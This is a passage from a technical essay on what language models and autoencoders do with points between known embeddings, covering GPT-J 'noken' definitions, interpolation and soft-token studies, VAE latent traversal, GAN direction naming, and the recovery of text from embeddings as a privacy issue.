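where m is the average of the vector's coordinates and s is their standard deviation. Multiplying x by 10 multiplies m and s by 10 too, so the result doesn't change. This matters because each layer adds corrections to the vector. If a noken is 1,000 units long and the corrections so far add up to 10, then after rescaling they make up only about 1% of what the next layer reads. One of the lost corrections might be the information that this is the word to define. Later layers would then look for such a word and not find one.

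Something similar could happen near the centroid, which is about 1.7 units from the origin. A random step of 0.1 from the centroid turns the vector by only about 3 degrees, so after rescaling it is almost indistinguishable from the average token. A step of 1 turns it by about 30 degrees, and a step of 10 by about 80. This would fit the finding that definitions vary most at distances of 5 to 10, where the random step dominates but the vector isn't yet long enough to outweigh the corrections.

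Watkins replied that the empty-string results "rule out any central significance of layer norm", because that prompt contains only ordinary tokens. This conclusion is too strong. The control shows that a model can produce the default definitions without an unusual vector, but not why the model treats so many unusual vectors as if they were empty. Layer normalisation could still be the reason. The control is stronger evidence against a stratified ontology than against the layer normalisation explanation. Watkins does suggest that models may interpret some nokens as something like an empty string, but calls this flimsy speculation.

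### Halfway between apples and bananas

Answers to narrower questions are easier to check. In *Language Models are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) moved in small steps from the embedding of "apples" to that of "bananas" and inserted each point into questions such as "Are ... red?". They recorded the probabilities of the next tokens so that they could see any gradual change. They tested Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Phi 3 Medium, Gemma 1 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

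As the inserted embedding moved from "apples" to "bananas", Llama 3's answer to whether the things were red shifted smoothly from yes to no, while its answer to whether they were a fruit stayed yes. When the prompt asked for their most common colour, the likeliest answer around the middle was "green" in Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral, and to some extent in Gemma 2. Points between "cats" and "dogs" always counted as animals, and whether they meowed depended on how far along the line they were. When Marro and colleagues asked the models to repeat the inserted word, the only likely answers were related to apples or bananas, so the midpoint was not simply the embedding of some third fruit.

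They conclude that the models have a concept of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is that apples and unripe bananas can both be green. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives the colour of apples as red with a probability of 45%, green with 40% and yellow with 5%, and that of bananas as yellow with 50%, green with 35% and red with 1%. Averaging the two sets of answers gives green 37.5%, yellow 27.5% and red 23%. Green becomes the top answer because it is the second most likely answer for both fruits, so a new top answer at the midpoint need not reflect a new concept.

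The appendix reports a larger test with 50 pairs of objects. For each pair, Marro and colleagues wrote four yes-or-no questions, each about a different property: one that both objects have, one that only the first has, one that only the second has, and one that neither has. That made 200 questions per model. They moved from the sentence about one object to the sentence about the other in 40 steps, and excluded cases where the two sentences had different numbers of tokens. This left 712 cases across the six models, or 59% of the total.

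They measured how abruptly the answer changed by dividing the steepest slope along the path by the total range of the answer. On a path of length 1, an even change would score 1, and a change entirely within one step would score about 40. The average was 6.2, with Llama 3 lowest at 5.0 and Phi 3 highest at 9.3. So the change is continuous, but much of it tends to happen over a fairly short stretch. This is compatible with the hard borders Watkins saw at temperature 0.

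The other measure was whether the probability of "yes" or "no" ever left the range between its values at the two ends. It did so by at least 5 percentage points in 148 of the 712 cases (21%), ranging from 10% for Gemma 2 to 32% for Llama 3. Marro and colleagues say that a simple interpolation between the two answers can't explain this. They are right, but the conclusion is weak, because neural networks are complicated curved functions, which often rise or dip between two points. The test doesn't include lines between unrelated words or towards random vectors, so we can't tell whether 21% is a lot.

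They also interpolated between logical words, such as "AND" and "OR", and reported "fuzzy" operators with intermediate truth values. The models often got the logic wrong even for the real words, which makes these results hard to interpret.

### Mixed tokens in reasoning models

The models in these experiments are now history. Even the newest of the six that Marro and colleagues used came out in 2024. Later work on points between words mostly concerns models that reason step by step before answering. Normally, such a model picks one token at each step and reads it back in as part of its input. *Soft Thinking* (2025) feeds back a mixture of token embeddings instead, each weighted by its probability. After "I hired a pet sitter to feed my", the next input might be

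0.6 × "dog" + 0.4 × "cat"

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that models given mixed tokens mostly don't follow several lines of reasoning at once, though that was the hope. All three reasoning models they tested, each with 32 billion parameters, did worse on average over eight benchmarks with mixed tokens than with ordinary sampling (72.1% against 78.5% for the model with the largest gap). In QwQ-32B, one of the three, the predictions after a mixture were nearly identical to those after the mixture's most probable token alone, and usually very different from those after its second most probable token.

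They also built mixtures with fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 from pairs of tokens that led to different continuations. Both continuations were detectable in the first two or three layers, but the one with the larger weight took over in later layers. If GPT-J works in a similar way, we would expect a switch near the midpoint, because the larger weight passes from one word to the other there.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, reached a similar conclusion by replacing a mixture with its most probable token and comparing the activations. The average cosine similarity was 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in a smaller model. However, in most of these mixtures, one token had nearly all the weight. Their average entropy (a measure of how evenly the weights are spread) in QwQ-32B was 0.18, about the same as for two tokens weighted 96 to 4. An even split between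 two tokens would score 0.69. Such a lopsided mixture should produce nearly the same activations as its main token, so the 60–40 experiment is better evidence.

Training seems to make a difference. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to reason with vectors instead of words, on a puzzle that rewards exploring several paths. These models showed signs of considering several candidates at once. A two-layer version solved 94.5% of the puzzles with its intermediate vectors and 13.8% without them. A model trained only on single tokens has not been trained to interpret mixtures. *Soft Thinking* acknowledges this and warns that such unfamiliar inputs can make a model's output unstable or cause it to collapse. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) adds that some weighted averages of token embeddings are less interpretable to a model than others.

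Mixing two embeddings in equal parts doesn't guarantee a vector that points halfway between them. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gave equal weight to the embedding of a placeholder for a missing word and an average of the embeddings of the words most likely to fill the gap. These two vectors were almost at right angles. The mixture was shorter than both of them 99.4% of the time, and on average its direction was 60% of the way from the placeholder to the candidate words. An experimenter who wants the halfway direction has to control direction and length separately.

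Researchers have also averaged whole passages. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) averages the embeddings of two training examples and prompts a model to copy out the result as text, which yields a new example. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a decoder trained on sentences turned the midpoint between a sentence about running in the park and one about walking in the library into "I like to walk in the park."

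### Telling content from default output

Four kinds of test can help to show that a point has content for a model.

The first test is whether different prompts give compatible answers about the same point. Watkins's nokens fail this test near the centroid. At a distance of 0.1, a prompt that began "According to the dictionary" gave "'to be' or 'to become'" about 90% of the time, while the original prompt gave definitions about people who do or don't belong to groups. When the later essay replaced "is" with "would be" in the prompt, GPT-J's definition of the centroid changed from someone who is not a member of a group to someone who is. Farther out, similar themes came up with every prompt, but Watkins drew new random points each time, so the results don't show whether any single noken would keep its definition. The midpoint between apples and bananas does better, since the answers about fruit,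 colour and shopping fit together. But consistency isn't enough, since GPT-4 defined even the empty string with perfect consistency across eleven prompts.

The second test is a comparison with random vectors of the same length. The regions around real words pass easily. GPT-J's definitions of points along the line through "broccoli" are about a vegetable, while its definitions of random points at the same distances almost never are. The random nokens can't pass, because they are the random vectors. Marro and colleagues didn't make this comparison. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) shows how informative it can be, though for activations rather than input embeddings. The experimenters added a vector at one position and checked whether the model could report where. Three models could often do this for vectors that stood for concepts. For random vectors of equal length,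 they gave the right position 0.84%, 6.71% and 0% of the time, and they were no more likely to report an added vector than when there was none.

The third is whether correct inferences follow. If a point stands for a kind of fruit, the model should also say that it grows on a plant and can't bark. Marro and colleagues' midpoints pass simple versions of this test, as fruits and as animals. Their 200 questions could have tested this properly, but the paper reports how smoothly the answers changed, not how often they were right. Watkins asked only for definitions. A model that treats the midpoint as "apples or bananas" would also pass, because whatever is true of both is true of either. Evidence for a new concept would have to include some property that mixing the answers for the two words can't explain.

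The last test, causal effect, is the easiest to pass and to misread. In both bodies of work, moving the point changed the output, but random vectors can also have large effects. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) added freshly drawn random vectors to the input of a small mathematics model that was performing poorly with an unfamiliar prompt format. Its accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose from 34.4% to 61.6%. The vectors carried no learned content, and their main effect was to make the first few words of the model's answers more varied. An effect is evidence of content only if different vectors have different effects, and those effects fit what the vectors supposedly mean.

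The point between "purple" and "trumpet", which GPT-J defined as a flower, would suit all four tests. One could ask GPT-J whether it has petals, whether it can make a sound and what colour it is, then repeat the questions with random vectors of the same length and with points between other pairs of words. Watkins's published results include only the definition of this point.

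## Latent traversal in variational autoencoders and the limits of the analogy

GPT-J was never trained on points between two words, so its training did not prepare it to handle them sensibly. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is deliberately trained to cover the space between examples. When the examples are images, a person can view the unnamed points as pictures. VAEs are therefore the best case for the idea that such points have content, though language models lack much of what makes VAEs work.

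### How training fills the gaps

An ordinary autoencoder turns each input into one point. In the VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, the encoder turns it into a small cloud of possible points. A training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder reads an input and outputs two numbers for each coordinate of the code, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
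2. For each coordinate, the program draws a random number ε from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and computes z = μ + σε.
3. The decoder turns z into an output, such as a picture.
4. The program calculates the loss and adjusts both networks to reduce it.

The loss is

reconstruction error + ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

where the sum runs over the coordinates of the code. The second term, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the cloud is from a standard normal distribution. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to it. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.6 adds about 0.7, and one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8.

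Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* that the clouds would shrink to almost nothing if the loss contained only the reconstruction error. Tiny, well-separated clouds make it clear which input the decoder should rebuild. The penalty is large for such clouds because μ² grows as a cloud moves away from the origin and −ln σ² grows without limit as σ approaches 0. Training balances the two terms, so the clouds gather around the origin and overlap.

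Suppose a code has one coordinate, and there are only two training images, a 4 with μ = −1 and a 7 with μ = +1. If σ is 0.05, the midpoint at 0 is 20 standard deviations from both means, and the decoder will never receive it in training. If σ is 0.6, about one draw in 21 for each image lands on the far side of the midpoint. The decoder then regularly receives codes near 0, and the correct output is sometimes the 4 and sometimes the 7. Its squared error is lowest if it returns an average of the two images, weighted by how likely each was to produce that code. At −0.5 the best output is 94% the 4 and 6% the 7, and at 0 it is an even blend.

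So the midpoint between two codes has a correct picture, which it lacked in an ordinary autoencoder. Blending a 4 with a 7 gives a large error for both, but blending two similar 4s adds little error, so training tends to put similar images next to each other. With thousands of digits, most of the averages look like plausible, slightly blurred digits. Kingma and Welling showed this with two-number codes by decoding a regular grid of points and printing the results as a map.

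A VAE is thus designed to give an in-between point content, though that content may be only an average of the training examples whose encoded distributions reach it.

### Moving along one axis

Latent traversal means changing one coordinate of a code step by step and decoding each result. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) did this with a VAE whose codes had ten coordinates. The experimenters encoded an image, kept nine coordinates fixed, and moved the remaining one across three standard deviations around the mean. If only the shape's size changes in the decoded images, the coordinate seems to represent size.

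A single point belongs to many concepts at once, and traversal also helps show which one is meant. A picture of a chair decoded from one point could illustrate the chair's width, angle or legs, but a row of pictures in which only the legs change singles out the legs.

In an ordinary VAE, several things usually change together. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the penalty by a number β greater than 1:

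loss = reconstruction error + β × KL divergence

Raising β increases the penalty on information in the code, which forces the network to describe its inputs more compactly. Higgins and colleagues expected this to produce disentangled codes, in which each coordinate responds to one independent factor in the data and hardly at all to the others.

They trained the network on photographs of celebrities (β = 250), chairs (β = 5) and computer-generated faces (β = 20), and moved single coordinates from −3 to 3. On the celebrity photographs, separate coordinates controlled head angle, emotion and hairstyle. With β = 1, the coordinate that turned the head also affected emotion, gender and whether the person wore glasses. On the chairs, one coordinate controlled the style of the legs, although the dataset had no labels for it and nobody had specified it as something to find. None of the three rival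 methods separated it out.

The results also depend on human judgment more than the word "unsupervised" suggests. Higgins and colleagues list "transition from an elderly male to younger female" as a single factor, though most people would call that two changes. They choose β either by using some labelled data or by looking at the pictures. Someone who keeps the network whose axes look most meaningful is using human concepts to select it.

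A high β also reduces detail. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) lists worse reconstruction as a limitation of the method, so a neatly organised code may omit fine differences between inputs.

### Why an axis has no guaranteed meaning

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can reliably find disentangled codes from unlabelled data without further assumptions. The simplest version of the argument uses a rotation.

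Suppose that z₁ controls the size of a shape and z₂ its colour, and that both follow a standard normal distribution. We can turn the axes by 45 degrees and define new coordinates:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The probability density at a point under a standard normal distribution depends only on the point's distance from the origin. A rotation doesn't change that distance, so the new coordinates are independent and standard normal, like the old ones. A decoder that first undoes the rotation and then proceeds as before will produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. But raising u₁ by 1 now raises the size and colour coordinates by 0.71 each.

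The method learns only from the images, and both versions fit them equally well. Any other angle works too, so there are infinitely many equivalent versions. Giving the codes a distribution that isn't round, such as a uniform one, doesn't solve the problem. The theorem shows that for every distribution with a density and independent coordinates, there are transformations that mix all the coordinates but leave the distribution unchanged.

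In practice, rotating the axes can change a VAE's loss. The encoder sets a separate σ for each coordinate but can't tilt the cloud. If size needs a precise code (σ = 0.1) and colour doesn't (σ = 0.9), rotating the axes would require a tilted cloud, so the loss would rise. If the clouds are round, rotation doesn't change the loss. Favouring some axes over others in this way is an example of the assumptions that Locatello and colleagues say are necessary. It can lead to axes that make sense to people, but only if the data suit it.

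They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six penalty strengths with 50 random starting points each, on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Settings that did best on one dataset and score beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time on a different dataset and score.

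So if a traversal changes only the legs of a chair, this is a fact about one trained network. Training with the same method from a different starting point may produce a network that mixes the legs with the width. The rotation doesn't destroy information, though. In the example above, size is still a direction in the space, diagonal to the new axes, and someone who knows what to look for can find it.

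### Paths between sentences

Bowman and colleagues applied the VAE to sentences and compared it with an ordinary autoencoder by decoding points on a straight line between two codes. The ordinary autoencoder went from a sentence about buying groceries to one about horses through "horses are to buy any groceries". The VAE went from "he was silent for a long moment" to "it was my turn" through "it was dark and cold" and "there was a pause", and every step was grammatical. Neighbouring sentences tended to be similar in length and grammatical structure, and to some extent in topic.

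However, a text decoder can write a good sentence with little help from the code, because it predicts each word from the words before it. In most of Bowman and colleagues' early training runs, the encoder gave every sentence the same standard normal distribution, which brought the penalty to zero and made the code useless, a failure called posterior collapse. They countered it by introducing the penalty gradually and hiding some of the preceding words from the decoder during training. Even so, the penalty averaged only about 2 nats on a standard collection of news text, so the code carried at most about 3 bits of information per sentence, as much as three yes-or-no answers.

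When the model was trained on novels, the code held more information about each sentence, but the output could still be fluent and wrong. The model reproduced "i went to the kitchen" exactly but turned "we looked out at the setting sun" into "they were laughing at the same time". Since the decoder can make this kind of error on a sentence it was supposed to reproduce, a fluent sentence decoded from a point between two encoded sentences is weak evidence of what that point contains. GPT-J's definitions of nokens raised the same problem.

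### Holes in the space

The penalty pulls each cloud towards the standard normal distribution but doesn't ensure that the clouds together cover it evenly. Regions they rarely reach are called holes, and the decoder gets little or no training there.

Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, encountered holes in the latent space when they tried to traverse sentiment. They trained a VAE with 80 latent coordinates on restaurant reviews and found one coordinate that alone predicted whether a review was positive with about 75% accuracy. In one example, they shifted this coordinate for a sentence complaining that a pizza had no toppings and lacked flavour. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sentence was still a complaint, but the pizza now lacked "pittsburgh sauce". A shift to the most extreme value seen in training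 made the review positive, but the sentence no longer mentioned the pizza and instead praised the service and the food "in charlotte". Larger shifts produced codes that were less likely under the distribution of training codes.

They also mapped the regions with many training codes, which formed a single connected region for images but many separate ones for text. As a remedy, they restricted part of the code to mixtures of a few learned vectors, so that training could cover nearly all of the permitted space. The output then described the same pizza as "full of spicy" and delicious, which is ungrammatical but positive.

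Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, looked at the decoder's output instead. They counted a point as lying in a hole if a tiny step from it changed the output by an unusually large amount. Holes were widespread in all five types of text VAE they tested, each trained on four datasets. One search of a small region of latent space found more than 200 holes along 85 short lines. This count depends partly on the definition, because changes were judged unusually large relative to those from other steps, and most sets of measurements have some outliers.

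The decoder still produces something like English in a hole, but the output reveals little about the neighbouring points. Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of the decoded sentences, which is lower for text that a separate language model can predict more easily. For a basic VAE trained on reviews, it averaged 428 in holes and 386 just outside them, compared with 18,241 for an untrained network. A typical sentence from a hole was "a crowd smiles at people", while the point next to it gave one about an old man playing with his dogs.

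*Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) disputes that text VAEs inherently have holes. It reports that the basic version has none, and that holes appear only when researchers try to prevent posterior collapse. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, since they used one of these preventive methods in all their models. A fully collapsed VAE has no holes because it gives every sentence the same cloud, which matches the standard normal distribution, but its codes then contain no information about the sentence.

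Holes remain a concern in current work. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) studies models that generate text by gradually removing noise from a vector and then decoding it. The experimenters took 100 pairs of real texts and decoded 101 evenly spaced points between the codes of each pair. All the models reproduced the texts at the ends accurately, but they differed in how well they decoded the points in between. Training the encoder together with the noise-removing network, rather than separately, reduced the worst perplexity along the path by a factor of about three. This suggests that the quality of the points in between depends largely on training.

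Low perplexity doesn't show that a path is gradual. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a measure of smoothness that divides the distance in meaning between the two end sentences by the sum of the distances between neighbouring sentences on the path. A path that wanders gets a low score, but one that repeats the first sentence five times and then switches to the last gets a perfect 1, because that single step covers the whole distance. The measure would therefore miss hard borders like the one between "broccoli" and "transistor" in GPT-J.

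### The midpoint of two random codes

Straight lines have another problem in spaces with many dimensions, even if there are no holes. A random code with 512 coordinates, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, has a squared length of about 512, because the square of each coordinate averages 1. Its length is therefore about √512, or 22.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so nearly all codes lie in a thin shell.

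Each coordinate of the midpoint is the average of two independent numbers, so its square averages only ½. The midpoint's length is therefore about √256 = 16, which puts it 6.6 units, or roughly nine standard deviations, inside the shell. Fewer than one random code in 10²¹ would be that short, so training a decoder on random codes will essentially never include one.

The midpoint is unusual because it is closer to the origin than either end. A standard normal distribution is densest at the origin, but in 512 dimensions the far greater volume farther out outweighs the lower density there, so samples rarely fall as close to the origin as the midpoint does.

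*Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) recommends spherical interpolation, or slerp, which follows an arc instead of a straight line:

slerp(a, b; λ) = [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] a + [sin(λθ) / sin θ] b

Here θ is the angle between the codes a and b, and λ runs from 0 to 1. Two random codes in 512 dimensions are almost at right angles, typically within about 2.5 degrees. For a right angle, both weights at the midpoint are sin 45°, or 0.71, instead of the 0.5 used on a straight line, so the length is again 22.6. In the paper's comparison, an image generator produced weak pictures from codes in the middle of straight lines but not from those in the middle of arcs.

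For two codes of equal length, the midpoints given by linear interpolation and slerp point in the same direction, and slerp only corrects the length. Slerp also depends on the assumption that codes lie on a sphere around the origin. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that image diffusion models satisfy this assumption only at high noise levels, although slerp typically works better at moderate ones. An arc can also pass through a hole in the latent space, just as a straight line can.

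GPT-J's token embeddings also form a shell, but it is centered on their centroid rather than the origin. The midpoint of two typical tokens lies well inside this shell, only about 0.7 units from the centroid. This shorter distance may explain some of the odd definitions found halfway between words. Repeating the experiment along arcs around the centroid would easily test this.

### Naming directions in an image generator

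The axes of a latent space have no guaranteed meaning, so in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) asked people to describe directions instead. They used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn random vectors into pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

Random directions tend to change many things in a picture at once, so the researchers searched for directions that changed the activations of a chosen layer as little as possible. They found 20 for each of 64 starting codes, or 1,280 in total, and applied each one to pictures of a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (here, an outdoor market). Paid participants on a crowdsourcing site saw each picture before and after the change and described the difference in their own words. The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct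 terms, of which 1,372 appeared more than once.

Most descriptions mentioned several changes, such as more snow, a darker sky and a colder feel. To separate them, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that a direction is roughly the sum of directions for the words that describe it:

d(tall red building) ≈ d(tall) + d(red) + d(building)

A standard regression can estimate a direction for each word from many descriptions that share words. The researchers admit that giving each word a single direction is a simplification, because "red" means different colours in "red hair" and "red brick".

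They then tested the named directions on new participants, who saw a starting picture and four altered versions and chose the version that matched a word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Test | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| New starting picture of the same kind of scene | 66% |
| A different kind of scene | 39% |
| Two words combined by averaging their directions | 44% |

The first result is good evidence that many of the directions match their labels. People recognised colours especially well, and everyone recognised "red" in kitchens. They did worse with words for size, angle and position. The paper says that people recognised the concept "a majority of the time" in a different kind of scene, but the figure was 39%. Some of those failures are understandable, since a concept such as kitchen appliances is hard to add to a picture of a lake. The test with combined words was harder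 than it looks, because two of the three wrong answers contained one of the right words.

This method can find and name a direction nobody had planned to look for, such as one that makes a market more festive. But the vocabulary includes only what the annotators put into words, so it omits any change they saw but couldn't describe or didn't think worth mentioning. The annotators also varied in how they described the same direction. The score for agreement in meaning between their descriptions was only slightly higher for the selected directions (0.393) than for random ones (0.375).

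### Where the analogy with language models fails

A path between two words may not work like a path between two faces, partly because no prior (the distribution that the penalty pulls codes towards) fills the gaps between token embeddings. GPT-J was trained only on the exact vectors of its tokens, not on points sampled around them. Other models gave orderly answers for points between apples and bananas, which shows that a language model can handle such inputs, but training never corrected its errors on them.

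Activations are a somewhat better match, because they take far more values than there are tokens, but they have no prior either. With a VAE, a researcher can check whether a code has a typical length, although a code of typical length can still fall in a hole. With activations, the researcher first has to estimate the normal region from examples.

Most text embedding models also have no matching decoder. A VAE trains its encoder and decoder together, and *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder. Anyone who wants to turn a text embedding back into text has to train a decoder afterwards, and that decoder may introduce its own biases. If it produces a strange sentence for a point between known embeddings, it is hard to tell whether the strangeness comes from the point or from the decoder.

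For unnamed concepts, the most important difference is what the decoder produces. A picture can show a variation to someone who has no word for it. Someone looking at a row of chairs can see the legs change, whether or not they decide to call this "leg style". A text decoder has to express every point in existing words, so at best it can paraphrase a concept that has no word or give examples of it.

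Examples can still convey a lot. Many of the sentences on Bowman and colleagues' paths share a grammatical pattern, which a reader could notice and continue without knowing any grammatical terms. Similarly, a series of texts could demonstrate a variation that none of them names. The reader would have to work out what the texts have in common and would need some assurance that the pattern came from the code, not from the decoder's tendency to produce it whatever the code.

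## Recovering text from an embedding

Most text embedding models have no decoder, so researchers have built separate ones to reconstruct a text from its embedding vector, a task called embedding inversion. The usual motive is privacy, because companies store embeddings of confidential documents in search databases, often assuming that nobody can recover the documents from them. The same methods also show how much of a vector's content a decoder can put into words, and what happens when the vector didn't come from any text.

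### Guess, embed, correct

The best-known method is Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It treats inversion as a search. If φ is the embedding model and e is the vector, the goal is to find

x̂ = the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e)

In other words, it looks for the text whose own embedding points most nearly in the same direction as e. Nobody can try every possible text, so Vec2Text uses two trained networks, an inverter and a corrector:

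1. The inverter takes e and writes a first guess.
2. The embedding model computes the guess's embedding, ê.
3. The corrector takes e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times.

The difference e − ê shows how the guess is wrong. In the two-colour space, if the target is (5, 5) and the guess's embedding is (8, 2), the difference is (−3, +3), so the next guess needs less blue and more green. The coordinates of a real embedding have no such labels, so the corrector has to learn from examples which changes of wording go with which differences. Morris and colleagues trained one version on 5 million Wikipedia passages and their 768-dimensional embeddings from GTR-base, an open model.

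One of their examples is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen:

| Guess | Born | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
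| 4 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The fourth guess differs from the third only by a comma. The second has the wrong birthday and birthplace despite a cosine of 0.99, so a very high cosine doesn't guarantee correct details.

On passages cut to 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right, although its average cosine with the target was 0.91. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 41% of the passages exactly. Reaching the commonly quoted 92% also required a beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in each round and continues from the ones whose embeddings are closest to e.

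The words seem to come from the embedding rather than from the inverter's first guess. When Morris and colleagues started the corrector from random tokens, it recovered 50.0% of passages after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess. They also trained a corrector that never received the embedding of its latest guess, and it recovered 4.2% of passages after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the normal version.

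### How well the result holds up

Recovery gets much harder as texts get longer. For text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model from 2022, Vec2Text exactly recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts but only 8.0% of texts averaging 81 tokens. It still recovered many of the words in the longer texts.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiment and got 94%, compared with 92% in the original. They used the trained networks that Morris and colleagues had published, so this confirms the measurement but doesn't test the training procedure. They also found that performance depends heavily on the text length a network was trained for. One trained on texts of up to 128 tokens matched the original result on 81-token texts, but recovered 4.8% of 32-token texts. The original 60.9% came from a separate network for short texts, which is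 not public.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested Vec2Text on two commercial embedding models and on GTR-base. They used 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed at most five rounds of correction without beam search. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
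|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

These figures show that newer commercial embeddings still contain enough information to reconstruct many sentences word for word. They are not comparable with the 92%, because the search was much shorter and the texts were different.

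It is less clear why some kinds of text are easier to recover. Many of the health questions follow templates such as "What are the symptoms of ...", which the decoder can complete partly from learned patterns. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they ran no control with shuffled embeddings or with no embedding, so they can't separate what the embedding contributed from what the decoder would have written without it. Learned patterns alone could hardly reproduce 47.4% of the health questions exactly, but they may explain much of the gap between the health questions and the general instructions.

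### Inversion without a trained inverter

Vec2Text needs a new pair of networks for every embedding model. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, avoid this with ZSinvert. An ordinary language model, prompted to tell a story, proposes likely next words. The program embeds each partial text, keeps the 30 with the highest cosine similarity to the target embedding, and extends those. It then repeats the search with a prompt to write something similar to the best text so far. Finally, a correction model rewrites the results. Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model on texts recovered from one model's embeddings and used it unchanged on three others.

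The output is rougher than Vec2Text's. From an email congratulating someone on a promotion to MD, the search recovered the congratulations, the promotion and "MD", but in garbled English. After correction, the four embedding models had token F1 scores between 50 and 60. Token F1 measures the overlap in tokens with the original text, where 100 means all tokens match.

For GTR-base, the correction step raised the token overlap with the original text from 32 to 54 but lowered the average cosine with the target embedding from 0.94 to 0.87. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the correction model never receiving the target embedding. The text with the higher cosine can therefore be the worse reconstruction. With an unnamed point, there is no original wording to check against, and a researcher who chose by cosine would have kept the garbled version.

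Other methods need even less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which uses a few examples to map the target model's embeddings into another model's space, and Zero2Text, which fits such a map while it searches. All the reconstruction methods the paper reviews require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, so none can recover text from an isolated vector from an unknown model.

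### When recovery is exact

For the activations inside a language model, there is a proof that different texts give different vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, consider the final activation at the last token of a prompt. For two different prompts s and s′, they define

h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

where θ stands for the model's weights and r for the activation. If the two prompts collide, h is zero. In the usual kind of language model, h is a very smooth function of the weights (mathematicians call it real-analytic), and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a thin curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Some choices of weights clearly keep the prompts apart, so h can't be zero everywhere. A model with random starting weights therefore has a collision with probability zero,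 and Nikolaou and colleagues prove that ordinary training doesn't change this.

A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. The proof of injectivity assumes exact numbers, but real computers round them, so two different prompts could still produce the same activations. A comparison of about 5 billion pairs of prompts found no such case. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from activations to the model's next-token probabilities.

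Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt exactly. It requires the activations at every position in one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces it. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small, about 10 of which were random strings of tokens.

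Recovering a whole passage from a single vector is harder. The last activation alone determines the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also uses the activations at every position, similarly notes that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer but that computing it is difficult. The theorem doesn't cover the many embeddings that average over all the tokens of a text. Earlier researchers had constructed pairs of texts with similar embeddings and no words in common, though Morris and colleagues found no sign that such collisions hindered Vec2Text.

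### Points that no text produced

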